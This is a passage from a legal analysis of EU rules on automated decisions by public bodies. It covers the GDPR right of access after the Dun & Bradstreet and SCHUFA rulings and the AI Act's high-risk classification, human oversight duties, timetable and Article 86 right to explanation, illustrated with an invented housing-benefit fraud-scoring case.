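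Austrian law had favoured the agency because, as a rule, it denied people access if disclosure would compromise a business or trade secret of the controller or a third party. EU law protects information as a trade secret if it is not generally known, has commercial value because it is secret, and its holder takes reasonable steps to keep it secret. The weights in a commercial scoring model could well qualify.

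The Court accepted that trade secrets can limit access. A controller that considers information protected must give it to the competent data protection authority or court, which weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the person may see. The same procedure applies to other people's personal data, such as the comparison scores that the expert wanted. According to recital 63, these considerations should not result in a refusal of all information. The Austrian rule conflicted with the GDPR because it settled in advance what an authority or court has to weigh case by case.

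This procedure lets an independent body examine a model without the owner having to publish it. But the person affected has to rely on that body's judgement and may have to wait for it. CK won her first court ruling in October 2019 and was still trying to have it enforced more than five years later.

### Later decisions

Twelve days after the judgment, the Austrian data protection authority (Datenschutzbehörde, 2025) wrote in a circular to the credit agencies' trade association that a general description of the scoring method would probably not be enough and that the explanation had to concern the person's own case. Agencies claiming trade secrets would have to submit the information to the authority, which warned that it could fine those that failed to provide access or to cooperate. It has since ordered a credit agency to give a complainant complete and intelligible information within four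 weeks. The privacy group noyb (2025) published that decision, which concerned scoring for an energy contract.

German courts have gone into more detail. In April 2025 the regional court in Bayreuth required an explanation of which data had influenced a credit score, how, and with what weight, and did not accept trade secrecy as a reason to withhold it. Its judgment, *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (2025), also makes it easier to show that Article 22 applies, because the court presumes that a credit score a business pays for largely determines what the business does, unless someone proves otherwise.

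In late 2025 the administrative court in Wiesbaden decided the case that had led to the SCHUFA judgment. PPC Land's *German court says SCHUFA must explain why credit scores hurt consumers* reports that the woman who brought the case had applied for a loan of €5,000 and had no negative entries on file. SCHUFA gave her a score of 85.96 per cent, which the bank classed as a "significantly increased to high risk". The court required SCHUFA to say which data it had used and why they predict creditworthiness, to rank the factors by influence, and to explain how changes in them would alter the score. SCHUFA also had to explain why 85.96 per cent meant a high risk, since most people would think it was a good score.

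SCHUFA did not have to disclose its formula or its statistical comparison groups. Its argument for secrecy was weak anyway, because it had already announced a new score that consumers would be able to calculate themselves from twelve criteria. The data protection authority in Hesse had accepted SCHUFA's general information in 2020, but the court required the authority to intervene. The authority may choose how to intervene, according to a summary of the ruling by IHK Saarland, the regional chamber of commerce.

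### What the judgment leaves open for public bodies

All these decisions concern credit scoring by companies. Because Article 15 does not distinguish between public and private controllers, the Court's answer also applies to public bodies, but only for automated decisions within the meaning of Article 22. The words "at least in those cases" allow for a wider duty, but the Court did not say whether one exists.

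Some national courts have rejected a wider duty. A Bavarian court held that people have no right to information about the logic of a score if no Article 22 decision was made (Gesetze Bayern, 2025). It added that the controller could rely on trade secrecy to withhold the algorithm. This second point is compatible with the Dun & Bradstreet judgment only if the court weighed the competing interests itself.

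Austria's Supreme Administrative Court, the Verwaltungsgerichtshof (2026), took a similar view of Article 22 in June. A mail-order company had looked up a customer's credit score and could have automatically refused to let the customer pay by invoice or instalments. A lower court ruled that this possibility was enough to require an explanation from the credit agency. The Supreme Administrative Court overturned the ruling because the lower court had not established that anyone had made a specific decision about the customer based on the score.

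Under this narrow reading, the tenant may have to show that the official merely signed what the model proposed, although only the municipality knows how the official works. The tenant could also lose the right to an explanation of the score if the municipality gave its officials enough time and authority to review each case properly, even though the score might still influence them. The tenant would then have to rely on the administrative duty to give reasons or, where it applies, on Article 86 of the AI Act.

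Article 23 of the GDPR also allows legislatures to restrict the right of access for purposes that include taxation, social security, official inspections and protecting the rights of others. The restriction must respect the essence of fundamental rights and be necessary and proportionate. The law must specify, where relevant, the scope of the restriction and the safeguards against abuse, and must normally require that people be told the restriction exists.

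A benefits agency might want such a law because applicants who know what raises a fraud score could adjust their answers. The Dun & Bradstreet judgment deals with trade secrets and other people's data, so it does not settle how much secrecy this argument can justify. A statute that kept all fraud models permanently secret would be much like the Austrian rule that the Court rejected. A statute that let an agency withhold specific details during an investigation would be easier to defend. The police have to explain less, because the right of access in the Law Enforcement Directive does not mention the logic of automated decisions.

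The third open question is what happens when a public body has bought its software. Dun & Bradstreet used its own scoring system and could explain it if required. A municipality may have only a manual and a licence that forbids inspecting the model. The judgment mentions the trade secrets of third parties, so a vendor's secrets should go through the same balancing procedure, but the municipality cannot submit information it does not have.

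The GDPR lets data protection authorities demand information from controllers and processors. This power covers a vendor that acts as the municipality's processor, but may not cover one that only sold the software. The duty to explain remains with the municipality as controller, and nothing in the judgment suggests that a contract could remove it. It is safest for a municipality to secure the documentation it needs, and permission to pass it on to an authority or court, before it buys the system.

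### What the tenant could demand

Suppose the official signed the suspension after seeing only the score, making the decision solely automated. When the municipality collected the tenant's data, it should have told the tenant that it decides on suspensions automatically, how the model works in general, and that a high score can stop payments. The tenant can now request a copy of the personal data the municipality used, including any it obtained from the tax office. The score of 75 is also personal data, even though the municipality generated it.

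The tenant can also demand an explanation of the suspension. A good answer would identify the entries that raised the score, starting with the most important, and say why the municipality considers them signs of incorrect information. It would mention the threshold of 70, explain what a score of 75 means, and say which changes in the data would have kept the score below 70. The municipality need not supply the model's full formula or other tenants' files. If it withholds anything else to protect the software company's secrets, it has to submit that information to the data protection authority or a court.

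The tenant could make this request even if the municipality had no legal basis for automating the suspension, since Article 15 is not limited to lawful automated decisions. However, a tenant with rent to pay may not be able to wait a month for the answer.

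## What human oversight does the AI Act require, and from when?

The AI Act requires human oversight of AI systems whose purpose is on its list of sensitive uses, whether the system makes the decision or only advises an official. Both the company that makes the system and the authority that uses it must arrange this oversight, starting in December 2027 at the earliest. By contrast, the GDPR's rules on automated decisions do not apply if an official took a meaningful part in the decision.

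### Which programs count as AI systems

The Act's definition of an AI system requires inference, so it excludes software that only executes rules written by people. A program that refuses housing benefit whenever income exceeds a limit infers nothing, because a programmer has specified every step. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) confirm that the Act does not cover every system that automates decisions.

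Some systems based on written rules count as AI under the Act, and some learned models may not. The AI Omnibus, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), added a list of AI technologies to the Act that includes expert systems. These combine rules and facts supplied by people to reach conclusions that nobody wrote down in advance. The Commission's separate guidelines on the definition, from February 2025, treat some uses of logistic regression as basic data processing, which falls outside the Act. A vendor of a simple fraud model might rely on that passage, but the argument is weak if the model has learned from old files which applications tend to contain incorrect information, because that is the kind of inference the definition describes.

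### The uses that make a system high-risk

The Act requires human oversight only for high-risk AI systems. Some of these are safety components of products such as lifts, but the more important group for public bodies is in Annex III, which lists specific uses in eight areas. Authorities regularly make decisions about individuals in seven of these areas, and the eighth is critical infrastructure, such as water and electricity supply.

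| Area of Annex III | Examples that concern public bodies |
|---|---|
| Biometrics | Identifying people at a distance by comparing their faces with a database |
| Education | Admitting pupils and students, evaluating learning outcomes |
| Employment | Recruiting staff, assigning civil servants to posts |
| Essential services and benefits | Evaluating eligibility for benefits; granting, reducing, revoking or reclaiming them; ranking emergency calls |
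| Law enforcement | Assessing the risk that someone will offend, reoffend or become a victim; evaluating evidence |
| Migration, asylum and borders | Assessing risks posed by people who want to enter; helping to examine asylum, visa and residence applications |
| Justice and democratic processes | Assisting judicial authorities |

The list is exhaustive. The Commission can amend it, but concluded in its first review in May 2026 that no immediate changes were necessary, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. An authority that uses a machine-learning model to score building permit applications would therefore have no oversight duties under the Act. The legislature acknowledged this risk in a recital of the AI Omnibus, which gives biased scoring of permit and licence applications as an example of how systems outside the high-risk category can restrict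 people's rights.

The entry on benefits covers those that people need to participate fully in society or to improve their standard of living. The European Commission's draft names housing, unemployment, family and minimum income benefits, among others, as well as services such as job training and childcare, so a system like the Austrian job-seeker algorithm, which would have steered access to training, would probably be high-risk. The draft excludes tax remission, however, because it is not a benefit as such, and recital 59 of the Act keeps the administrative procedures of tax and customs authorities out of the law enforcement category. A learned model that a tax office uses to select returns for audit may therefore not be high-risk, although a similar model used by a benefits agency would be.

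Under the Commission's draft guidelines, the municipality's system in the invented case is very likely high-risk. One of their examples is a system that checks benefit applications for irregularities or signs of fraud and flags some for a human case handler. The Commission considers it high-risk because a flag determines whether an application faces further scrutiny, delay, suspension or refusal. Under the GDPR, by contrast, it is uncertain whether selecting someone for an investigation counts as a decision.

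The case handler in this example does not change the classification. In the Commission's view, human involvement does not alter a system's intended purpose, so a provider cannot make the system low-risk simply by requiring an official to confirm each result. An agency that gives its officials enough time and authority to keep its decisions outside Article 22 of the GDPR will still have to comply with the AI Act.

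Purpose is harder to establish for general language models, which their makers sell for almost any task. According to the draft, a provider that presents its system as broadly applicable and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses has made those uses part of the intended purpose. Excluding them in the terms of service is not enough if the advertising suggests otherwise. If the provider has clearly excluded decisions on benefits and a municipality uses the chatbot for them anyway, the municipality has changed the intended purpose and, under Article 25, takes on the duties of a provider. The original provider normally has to help the new one with documentation and technical access. Under the amended Article 25, however, it owes no such help if it clearly specified that nobody was to turn its system into a high-risk one, and the municipality would then have to demonstrate the safety of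 a model that it did not build and cannot inspect.

### Exemptions for minor tasks

Article 6(3) lets a provider exempt a system that has a use listed in Annex III but does not materially influence the outcome of decisions. The system must meet at least one of four conditions, which the Commission wants providers to interpret narrowly.

Under the first condition, a system may perform a narrow procedural task, such as sorting scanned documents into fixed folders or finding duplicates. Software that marks some documents as more useful than others does not meet this condition, because deciding what matters is already part of assessing the case. Under the second, a system may improve work that a person has completed, for example by making the wording of a finished decision clearer. Under the third, it may compare completed decisions with earlier ones and point out deviations, as long as it does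 not replace or influence the original assessment without proper human review. Under the fourth, it may do preparatory work, such as finding the statutes and internal guidelines that an official will need.

Under the European Commission's draft, a chatbot that tells a case handler an applicant's age from the file is exempt because it supplies existing facts, but one that answers legal questions about the applicant's eligibility is high-risk because its answers shape the decision. An agency that buys a single assistant for both tasks would have to treat it as high-risk. A provider cannot avoid this classification by splitting a system into harmless-looking modules, because the Commission assesses them together if their joint output influences individual decisions.

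The draft is less convincing on summaries. It exempts software that summarises medical reports for decisions on healthcare benefits, because the case handler must review the relevant information in them before deciding. Yet a summary can omit a detail that would have entitled the applicant to the benefit, and a case handler who trusts the summary will not look for it. The exemption therefore depends on case handlers reading the original reports, which the software was supposed to make unnecessary. It also fits poorly with the Commission's own position that a requirement for human involvement does not by itself make a system low-risk.

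None of the exemptions is available if the system profiles people. Article 6(3) adopts the GDPR's definition of profiling, under which a system profiles people if it uses personal data to evaluate them. Sorting applicants by age is not necessarily profiling if nobody draws conclusions about them from it. According to the draft, a customs system that assesses containers by their route and contents is not profiling, because it evaluates goods. The housing-benefit model does evaluate people, because it uses tenants' data to predict whether they have supplied incorrect information. It would therefore be high-risk even if the software company could describe the score as only preparation for an investigation.

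Providers decide for themselves whether an exemption applies. They must document their reasons beforehand and register the system in an EU database, and supervisors can request the documentation and correct a wrong classification. The AI Omnibus kept the registration requirement, but providers now only have to enter which condition they rely on and no longer have to summarise why they consider the system exempt. A benefits recipient or journalist who searches the database will therefore see that a provider calls its system preparatory, but not the provider's reasons.

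These guidelines are still a draft, which the Commission published on 19 May 2026 and took comments on until 23 July. No final version had appeared by early December, but Secure Privacy, a compliance software vendor, reports that the Commission intends to adopt one by the end of 2026. The final guidelines will not be binding, since only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but supervisors will probably use them as a starting point.

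### What the provider must build

Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use, according to *Article 14*, a page of the Commission's AI Act Service Desk. Oversight should prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from reasonably foreseeable misuse. The measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and context of use. The provider can build them into the system where technically feasible, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both.

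Article 14(4) describes what the system must enable the people who oversee it to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

1. understand the system's capacities and limitations well enough to monitor it and notice when something goes wrong;
2. remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated recommendation even when other information shows it is wrong;
3. interpret the output correctly, with the help of any available tools;
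4. decide not to use the system in a particular situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
5. intervene in its operation or interrupt it, for instance with a stop button that brings it to a safe state.

In the invented case, a screen showing only a name and a score of 75 would hardly meet these requirements. The official should at least be able to see which entries raised the score, find out how often the model is wrong about similar applications, and easily let the payments continue. A stop function that only shuts down the model would not restore payments the model has already helped to suspend, so a safe state for a benefits system ought to be one in which people continue to be paid.

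The second ability is the weakest of the five. The provider must make it possible for officials to remain aware of automation bias, which it might attempt with a warning on the screen and a page in the manual. Article 14 does not require evidence that the warning changes what officials do. As *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) points out, it is still difficult to define when oversight is effective or when overseers understand a system's limitations well enough, and testing for compliance will be complex as well. (The experiments on whether warnings and explanations help are a separate matter.)

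The strictest rule, in Article 14(5), applies only to remote biometric identification. A deployer may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law can waive this requirement as disproportionate for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum. The police and border authorities, which have the most reason to use such systems, may therefore be exempt. No comparable rule exists for benefits, so a single official can suspend a tenant's only source of rent money based on a score.

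### What the provider must tell the authority

Article 13 requires providers to make high-risk systems transparent enough that deployers can interpret the output and use it appropriately. The instructions for use must explain the system's purpose, accuracy and known limitations, as well as its performance for particular groups of people where appropriate. They must also describe the oversight measures, including any technical means of interpreting the output, and explain how deployers can collect and read the system's logs.

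This could be one of the Act's most useful provisions for a public body that buys its software. A municipality that has to explain a suspension under the GDPR can expect instructions that help it understand a score of 75. However, the applicant has no right to see those instructions. They also describe the model in general, so the municipality still has to work out what happened in the individual case.

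### What the public body must do

Article 26 requires deployers to use a high-risk system according to its instructions and to assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Much of this resembles the GDPR's conditions for meaningful human involvement. The article does not mention time, but an official who has to sign forty suspensions in a morning can hardly be said to have the necessary support. An explicit reference to time would have been better, since an understaffed authority is more likely to cut the time for review than the training.

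Article 14 also differs from the GDPR in that it concerns oversight of a system. Apart from biometric matches, the Act does not generally require anyone to examine each output before it takes effect. A benefits agency could therefore automate its decisions and assign a small team to monitor the system, check samples and stop it if errors accumulated. That might satisfy the AI Act if the risks were low enough, but nobody would be meaningfully involved in the individual decisions, so the agency would still need a law authorising them under Article 22 of the GDPR.

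The authority must also ensure that the data it feeds into the system are relevant and sufficiently representative, as far as it controls them. It must monitor how the system works, and if it has reason to believe that the system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use and alert the provider and the supervisor. It must normally keep the logs for at least six months. If the logs record what the model recommended and the case files record what officials decided, the authority can calculate its override rate, the share of recommendations that officials changed. Public authorities must also register their use of most high-risk systems.

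According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, a deployer must inform people when it uses high-risk AI in decisions about them. This duty covers Annex III systems that only assist with a decision as well as those that make it. Recital 93 says the notice should describe the system's purpose and the type of decision, and mention the right to an explanation under the Act. The tenant would therefore learn about the model even if an official had carefully reviewed the file, in which case some national courts would deny any right under the GDPR to information about the score. But the Act sets no deadline for the notice, and people may get only a general sentence about AI on an application form.

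### The fundamental rights impact assessment

Before first using most Annex III systems, a public body must also assess their impact on fundamental rights (critical infrastructure systems are exempt). Under Article 27, it must describe the procedure in which it will use the system, how long and how often it will use it, and which groups of people the system is likely to affect. It must identify the specific risks of harm to those groups, describe how it will implement human oversight, and say what it will do if the risks materialise, including how people can complain. It must notify the supervisor of the results.

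For the housing-benefit model, the municipality would have to write down who reviews the flagged applications and what happens if it wrongly suspends a tenant's payments. Doing so before the first suspension makes it more likely that someone is responsible for handling mistakes. However, Article 27 does not prohibit a system whose assessment turns out badly, and an authority can describe an oversight procedure that its staff have no time to follow.

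The GDPR already requires an impact assessment for risky processing of personal data. The AI Omnibus now allows an authority to refer to the relevant parts of that assessment or copy them into the new one. The AI Office, the Commission's department for AI, is to provide a questionnaire template. Reusing material makes sense for facts that both assessments need, such as which data the model uses. Treating the two as the same exercise would be a mistake, because a data protection assessment may cover security and storage in detail but barely cover tenants who lose their homes.

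### No technical standard yet

Providers were supposed to have technical standards that translate Article 14 into concrete specifications. European standardisation bodies draw up these harmonised standards at the Commission's request. Once the EU has published one in its Official Journal, supervisors presume that systems following it comply with the corresponding requirements. The Commission asked for standards on high-risk systems in May 2023. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), updated in October 2026, the bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They published a quality management standard in October 2026, but the others, including those relevant to human oversight, were still in development.

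In the meantime, providers can consult a guideline on Article 14 by Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA. It refers to the Act as it stood in June 2024, but the AI Omnibus did not amend Article 14, so the provisions it explains are still current. The Commission must also issue guidelines on the requirements for high-risk systems, and the AI Omnibus extended this task to deployers' duties under Article 26. Neither AESIA's guideline nor the Commission's guidelines create a presumption of compliance.

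A standard could require that an official be able to reject a score as easily as accept it, or specify how a provider should test a screen with its intended users. Specifying how many files an official can review in an hour would be much harder, because that depends on the benefit, the quality of the files and the consequences of a mistake.

### Can a provider design oversight for someone else?

The Act gives the provider much of the responsibility for designing oversight that the provider will never carry out. In the invented case, the software company has not met the officials, does not set their targets and may not know about the forty suspensions. It could write in the manual that a trained official should carefully review every score above 70, sell the system to fifty municipalities, and leave each of them to find the staff. Since Article 14 allows measures carried out by the deployer,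 a provider has some incentive to choose those over expensive changes to its software.

A municipality cannot build an explanation screen or a stop function into a model it has no access to. The provider can, and it is better placed than fifty separate customers to measure the model's error rates. It cannot just assume an ideal official, because Article 9 requires it to consider the knowledge and training it can expect of deployers and the likely context of use, and Article 72 requires it to monitor the system after the sale. Article 26(3) leaves the deployer free to organise its own resources when it implements the measures the provider has specified.

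This reply is persuasive for the software but less so for the workload. The provider has to anticipate how people will use its system, and the deployer has to staff it, but no article sets a minimum time per case or obliges the provider to refuse a sale to an understaffed authority. Before signing a contract, municipalities could close part of this gap by asking vendors to test the system with the municipality's own officials at a realistic pace. If an authority develops its own system and uses it under its own name, it is both provider and deployer, so the objection largely disappears.

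### The timetable

None of these duties under Articles 13, 14, 26 and 27 applies yet. They were due to take effect for Annex III systems on 2 August 2026, but the AI Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 because the standards were late and many member states had not set up their supervisory authorities.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Definitions, the first prohibitions and the original AI literacy duty |
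| 27 July 2026 | The AI Omnibus, with the reworded literacy duty |
| 2 August 2026 | The Act in general, with exceptions for high-risk systems and some other rules |
| 2 December 2027 | Requirements for Annex III high-risk systems |
| 2 August 2028 | Requirements for high-risk systems in regulated products |
| 2 August 2030 | Final deadline for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

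The postponement covers the first three sections of Chapter III, so it does not apply to the right to an explanation in Article 86, which is in another chapter.

Under the amended Article 111(2), the Act applies to an older high-risk system only if its design changes significantly after the new rules take effect. An Annex III system counts as older if its provider placed it on the market or put it into service before 2 December 2027. The Commission's draft guidelines still give the previous cut-off of 2 August 2026. Providers and deployers of older high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such a change.

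A recital of the AI Omnibus ties this grace period to the date the provider first sold or introduced a given type and model, not the date a particular customer received its copy. If the software company launches its housing-benefit model in November 2027, another municipality can buy the same model in 2029 and need not meet the high-risk requirements until August 2030. Vendors therefore have a reason to launch products before the cut-off and change them as little as possible afterwards, even if officials need a better screen.

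It is also unclear what counts as a significant change in design. Developers often retrain a model on recent files, which can alter many people's scores while the software looks the same. The recital mentions only the design, so a vendor could argue that routine retraining does not end the grace period. The 2030 deadline may also have a gap, because it covers systems intended for use "by public authorities", whereas the benefits entry in Annex III also covers use on their behalf. A private contractor that assesses benefit claims with an older system might argue that the deadline does not apply.

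### Training for reviewers until then

Article 4 of the Act contains a duty on AI literacy that already applies and affects reviewers. AI literacy means the skills and knowledge people need to use AI systems in an informed way and to be aware of their risks. The duty covers all AI systems, including those that are not high-risk, and extends to contractors who operate them on an authority's behalf.

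Originally, providers and deployers had to take measures to ensure, as far as they could, "a sufficient level" of AI literacy among their staff. Since July 2026 they have had to take measures "to support the development of AI literacy", but need not guarantee any specific level for any individual. They still have to consider what their staff already know, how they will use the system and on whom. The legislature justified the change by citing the burden, particularly on smaller enterprises, but the weaker duty also applies to a national tax authority. The Commission is to publish practical examples of compliance.

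A municipality that offers its officials a suitable course on the housing-benefit model would probably now satisfy Article 4, even if some of them finished it without understanding what a score of 75 means. The original wording at least gave a supervisor grounds to ask whether the course was sufficient. From December 2027, or August 2030 for an older system, Article 26 will set a higher standard by requiring the officials who oversee a high-risk system to actually have the necessary competence and training. The AI Omnibus did not weaken that requirement. Until it applies, the main reason to train these officials properly is the GDPR, because a municipality with no law that authorises automated suspensions needs officials who know enough to disagree with the score.

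## What does the AI Act's right to explanation add?

Article 86 of the AI Act entitles people to an explanation of certain decisions that an authority or company based on a high-risk AI system's output. This right can apply even if an official reviewed the file and made the decision. Under the GDPR, such a review may leave the person with no right to know how the model worked.

### How the right entered the Act

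The European Commission's original proposal for the AI Act contained no right to an explanation. According to *On the relative importance of the AI Act right to explanation* (2024), an article from the Dutch research programme AlgoSoc, the Commission left it out because it expected testing, risk management and human oversight to prevent most wrong or biased decisions. If a system still infringed someone's rights, the Commission expected the transparency and traceability rules to help that person seek redress, presumably under existing law.

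The European Parliament added a right to an explanation in June 2023, as Article 68c of its amendments. *Enlightenment 4.0* (Hospes, Müller and colleagues, 2025), a report for Austria's social affairs ministry, compares that version with the final one. Parliament's text also protected people who considered that a decision had harmed their socio-economic well-being, and it required deployers to explain the decision's "main parameters" and the related input data. The negotiators removed the references to well-being and input data, and replaced "parameters" with "elements". These changes support a narrow reading of several phrases in Article 86.

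### How much the system must contribute

Article 86 covers decisions that a deployer bases on output from a high-risk AI system listed in Annex III, except in one of the annex's eight areas, critical infrastructure. A household that loses its water because an AI safety system shut down a pump therefore cannot rely on Article 86. People also cannot demand an explanation if the system is exempt from the high-risk category because it only performs a minor task. AlgoSoc warns that operators could use these exemptions to avoid the safeguards. The housing-benefit model in the invented case is not exempt, because it profiles people.

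The Act is less clear about how much the output must have influenced the decision. Article 86 requires a decision "on the basis of" the output, but recital 171 refers to decisions based "mainly" on it. Feiler and Forgó, whose commentary Hospes and colleagues cite, conclude that Article 86 does not cover decisions that a system only partly prepared. Hospes and colleagues disagree, because a recital cannot override the article it introduces. In their view, Article 86 applies if the output was relevant and played more than a subordinate role.

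Suppose the official sees the score of 75, opens the file, finds that the stated income differs from the tax record and suspends payment. On the strict reading, the municipality could argue that it need not explain the score because it based the decision mainly on the mismatch. On the broader reading, it would probably owe an explanation, since the score prompted the suspension procedure and may have affected how the official saw the mismatch. The broader reading fits the article better, because the strict one would largely confine the right to cases in which the official relied so heavily on the score that the GDPR might apply anyway.

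Article 86 also assumes that the organisation using the system takes the decision. But these roles may belong to different bodies, for example when a ministry runs the model and a municipality suspends payments based on its scores. Hospes and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which a phone company buys a score from a credit agency. They think the customer can probably ask the agency for an explanation, because the score can itself be a decision that prepares the final one. A tenant whose payments are suspended would do best to ask both the ministry and the municipality.

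### An adverse effect as the person sees it

The decision must have legal effects or similarly significant ones, much as in Article 22 of the GDPR. Article 86 adds that it must affect people "in a way that they consider" adverse to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Because the person's own view counts, a municipality cannot refuse an explanation merely because it considers a suspension harmless. However, someone upset about a trivial decision still has no claim, because the effect must also be significant.

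Lawyers disagree about whether a purely financial loss is enough. The removal of the reference to socio-economic well-being from Parliament's text suggests that it is not, but Hospes and colleagues infer from recital 5 of the Act that economic damage can also infringe fundamental rights. The tenant has a strong case either way, because the suspension changes a legal entitlement and Article 34 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights recognises a right to social and housing assistance. Article 86 probably does not cover favourable decisions, so a tenant whose renewal the model approved would probably have no right to an explanation under it.

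Article 86 refers to an affected "person", which could include a company, whereas other provisions of the Act expressly mention natural persons. Hospes and colleagues advise deployers to assume that the article covers companies too. They consider it unfair to distinguish between a one-person company and someone who runs the same business without incorporating it. Few public-sector cases will depend on this, since most entries in Annex III concern natural persons.

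### What the deployer must explain

People can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. Hospes and colleagues interpret the system's role to include when in the procedure the authority used it, why, how far it determined the result, and how much discretion officials had to depart from it. The authority should also explain how officials used that discretion in the individual case.

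If the official signed forty suspensions in a morning after seeing only the scores, an honest account of the model's role would show that no human had a meaningful part in the decision. The tenant could then argue that the municipality had breached Article 22 of the GDPR. To avoid this, a municipality may be tempted to write only that "an official made the final decision". On Hospes and colleagues' reading, that would not be a sufficient explanation.

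The Act does not define the main elements of a decision. Hospes and colleagues include the factors that led to the result, the data behind them and how much weight they carried. They count the input data, even though the reference to it was removed from Parliament's text, because under recital 171 the explanation should help people exercise their rights, and a tenant who does not know which data the model used can hardly correct them. Hacker, whom they cite, does not think a deployer must generally identify the most influential features of the input data, but makes an exception if these are among the main elements of the decision. That exception will often apply. If an income mismatch raised the tenant's score above the threshold, the municipality would struggle to explain the suspension without mentioning it.

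Dirutigliano and Baldini (2025), in *The Right to Explanation*, also want explanations to include a causal account, since a list of statistical associations may not give people enough to contest a decision. A learned model allows this only partly. The municipality can truthfully explain that two changes of address raised the score, that the score exceeded 70, and that the official suspended payment for this reason. It cannot say that moving house caused the tenant to give incorrect information, because the model has learned only that the two were correlated in past files. A good explanation would include this limitation, which would also give the tenant a point to contest.

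The Commission does not have to issue guidance on any of these questions. Dirutigliano and Baldini note that Article 86 is not on Article 96's list of subjects that require guidelines. The AI Omnibus added subjects to that list in July 2026, but not Article 86. The Act also sets no deadline, form or fee for the explanation. Hospes and colleagues recommend following the GDPR, under which the municipality would have to answer free of charge and normally within a month. This is sensible, since a tenant can make requests under both laws in one letter, but a court might not accept the analogy.

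Only the deployer has to provide the explanation. Dirutigliano and Baldini criticise this because the provider may be the only one that understands the model, and Article 86 does not require it to help. The provider must supply general instructions under Article 13, but for any further help a public body depends on its contract, and a small municipality may not be able to negotiate good terms with a large vendor. Still, it is simpler for the tenant to deal with the authority that stopped the payment than to find out which company built the model.

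### Exceptions and overlap with the GDPR

Under paragraph 2, the right does not apply where EU law, or national law that complies with EU law, provides for an exception or restriction. Dirutigliano and Baldini accept secrecy for algorithms that select taxpayers for audits or support customs and counter-terrorism work, if the public interest outweighs the individual's. Unlike the corresponding provision of the GDPR, paragraph 2 does not list the purposes that justify a restriction or the safeguards that the law must contain, so courts will have to derive the limits from the Charter and other EU law.

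The exceptions could matter most in policing. The Law Enforcement Directive gives people no express right to learn the logic of an automated decision, so Article 86 could add a good deal for someone whom a listed system has assessed as likely to reoffend. But legislatures are also likely to want exceptions for policing.

Paragraph 3 limits Article 86 to cases in which EU law does not already provide the same right. Hospes and colleagues understand this mainly as a reference to the GDPR's right of access in connection with Article 22. The words "only to the extent" suggest that Article 86 still covers whatever the other right leaves out. For example, some of the model's input may fall outside the GDPR because it is not personal data. Since paragraph 3 mentions only EU law, a duty to give reasons under purely national law does not displace Article 86.

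| | GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An automated decision within the meaning of Article 22 | A decision based on output from a listed high-risk AI system, with effects the person considers adverse |
| Human in the loop | No right, on the narrow reading, if a human had a meaningful part | The right can apply even if a human decided |
| Content | The procedure and principles applied to the person's data, and the consequences | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |
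| Who answers | The controller | The deployer |

In the invented case, the municipality is both controller and deployer. The GDPR covers some decisions that Article 86 does not, such as an automatic refusal by a program that only executes written rules. Another example is an automated decision on a building permit, because Annex III does not list that use.

### Duplication or a filled gap?

AlgoSoc reads the SCHUFA judgment as extending the GDPR to some decisions that are only partly automated, and argues that this leaves little for Article 86 to add. It published this argument in April 2024, and the Court of Justice has since strengthened it by recognising a right to an explanation in the Dun & Bradstreet case. AlgoSoc also suggests that people might find it easier to ask a national court for a system's technical documentation, logs and instructions than to prove that Article 86 applies.

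That alternative would not help many benefit recipients, because they would have to start legal proceedings and then make sense of documents written for engineers. Article 86 lets them write to the authority and ask for an answer they can understand. AlgoSoc acknowledges this advantage and concludes that the right is useful despite the overlap. Its examples of what the GDPR misses include only partly automated decisions on public benefits, and systems that organise work, schooling or policing without using personal data.

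Hospes and colleagues reject another version of the duplication argument, which holds that the Act's rules on transparency and human oversight make Article 86 unnecessary. They argue convincingly that those rules do not oblige a deployer to explain anything to the person affected.

Article 86 is most useful when nobody outside the authority knows how carefully the official worked, because the tenant no longer has to prove that the official merely signed off on the model's output. If the municipality says that the model decided, it owes an explanation under the GDPR, and if it says that the official decided with the model's help, it owes one under the AI Act, at least on the broader reading of "on the basis of". On the strict reading, neither right covers decisions that the model influenced but did not mainly determine.

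AlgoSoc is less convincing on fraud detection, which it says the GDPR often does not cover because officials investigate the people the algorithm selects. Like Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 requires a decision with legal or similarly significant effects. If being selected for a check is not serious enough for Article 22, a court may well reach the same conclusion under Article 86. The right would then arise only when the authority suspends, reduces or reclaims a benefit.

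### When does the right apply?

On one reading, Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, the AI Act's general starting date. Holistic AI's *Article 113 Entry into Force and Application* reproduces the amended list of provisions that start on other dates, and the list includes neither Article 86 nor its chapter, Chapter IX. Because the list singles out individual paragraphs, the legislature is unlikely to have forgotten an entire article. The European Union's reasons for the postponement also fit Article 86 poorly, since a municipality does not need a technical standard to tell a tenant why it stopped a payment.

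On the other reading, the right cannot take effect before 2 December 2027. It applies only where a high-risk AI system is involved, and Article 6, which determines which systems are high-risk, is among the postponed provisions. Until then, no Annex III system would legally be high-risk, so Article 86 would have nothing to apply to. The duties that make the right workable, such as the provider's duty to supply instructions and the deployer's duty to notify the people affected, start on the same date.

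The Act's wording supports a counterargument. Article 111(2) uses the term "high-risk AI systems" for systems that came onto the market before the new rules, so the term can describe a system to which those rules do not yet apply. A court could therefore use Article 6 and Annex III to identify the systems covered by Article 86 without imposing the postponed duties. It would also have to apply the exemptions for minor tasks early, or the right to explanation would cover more systems in 2026 than in 2028.

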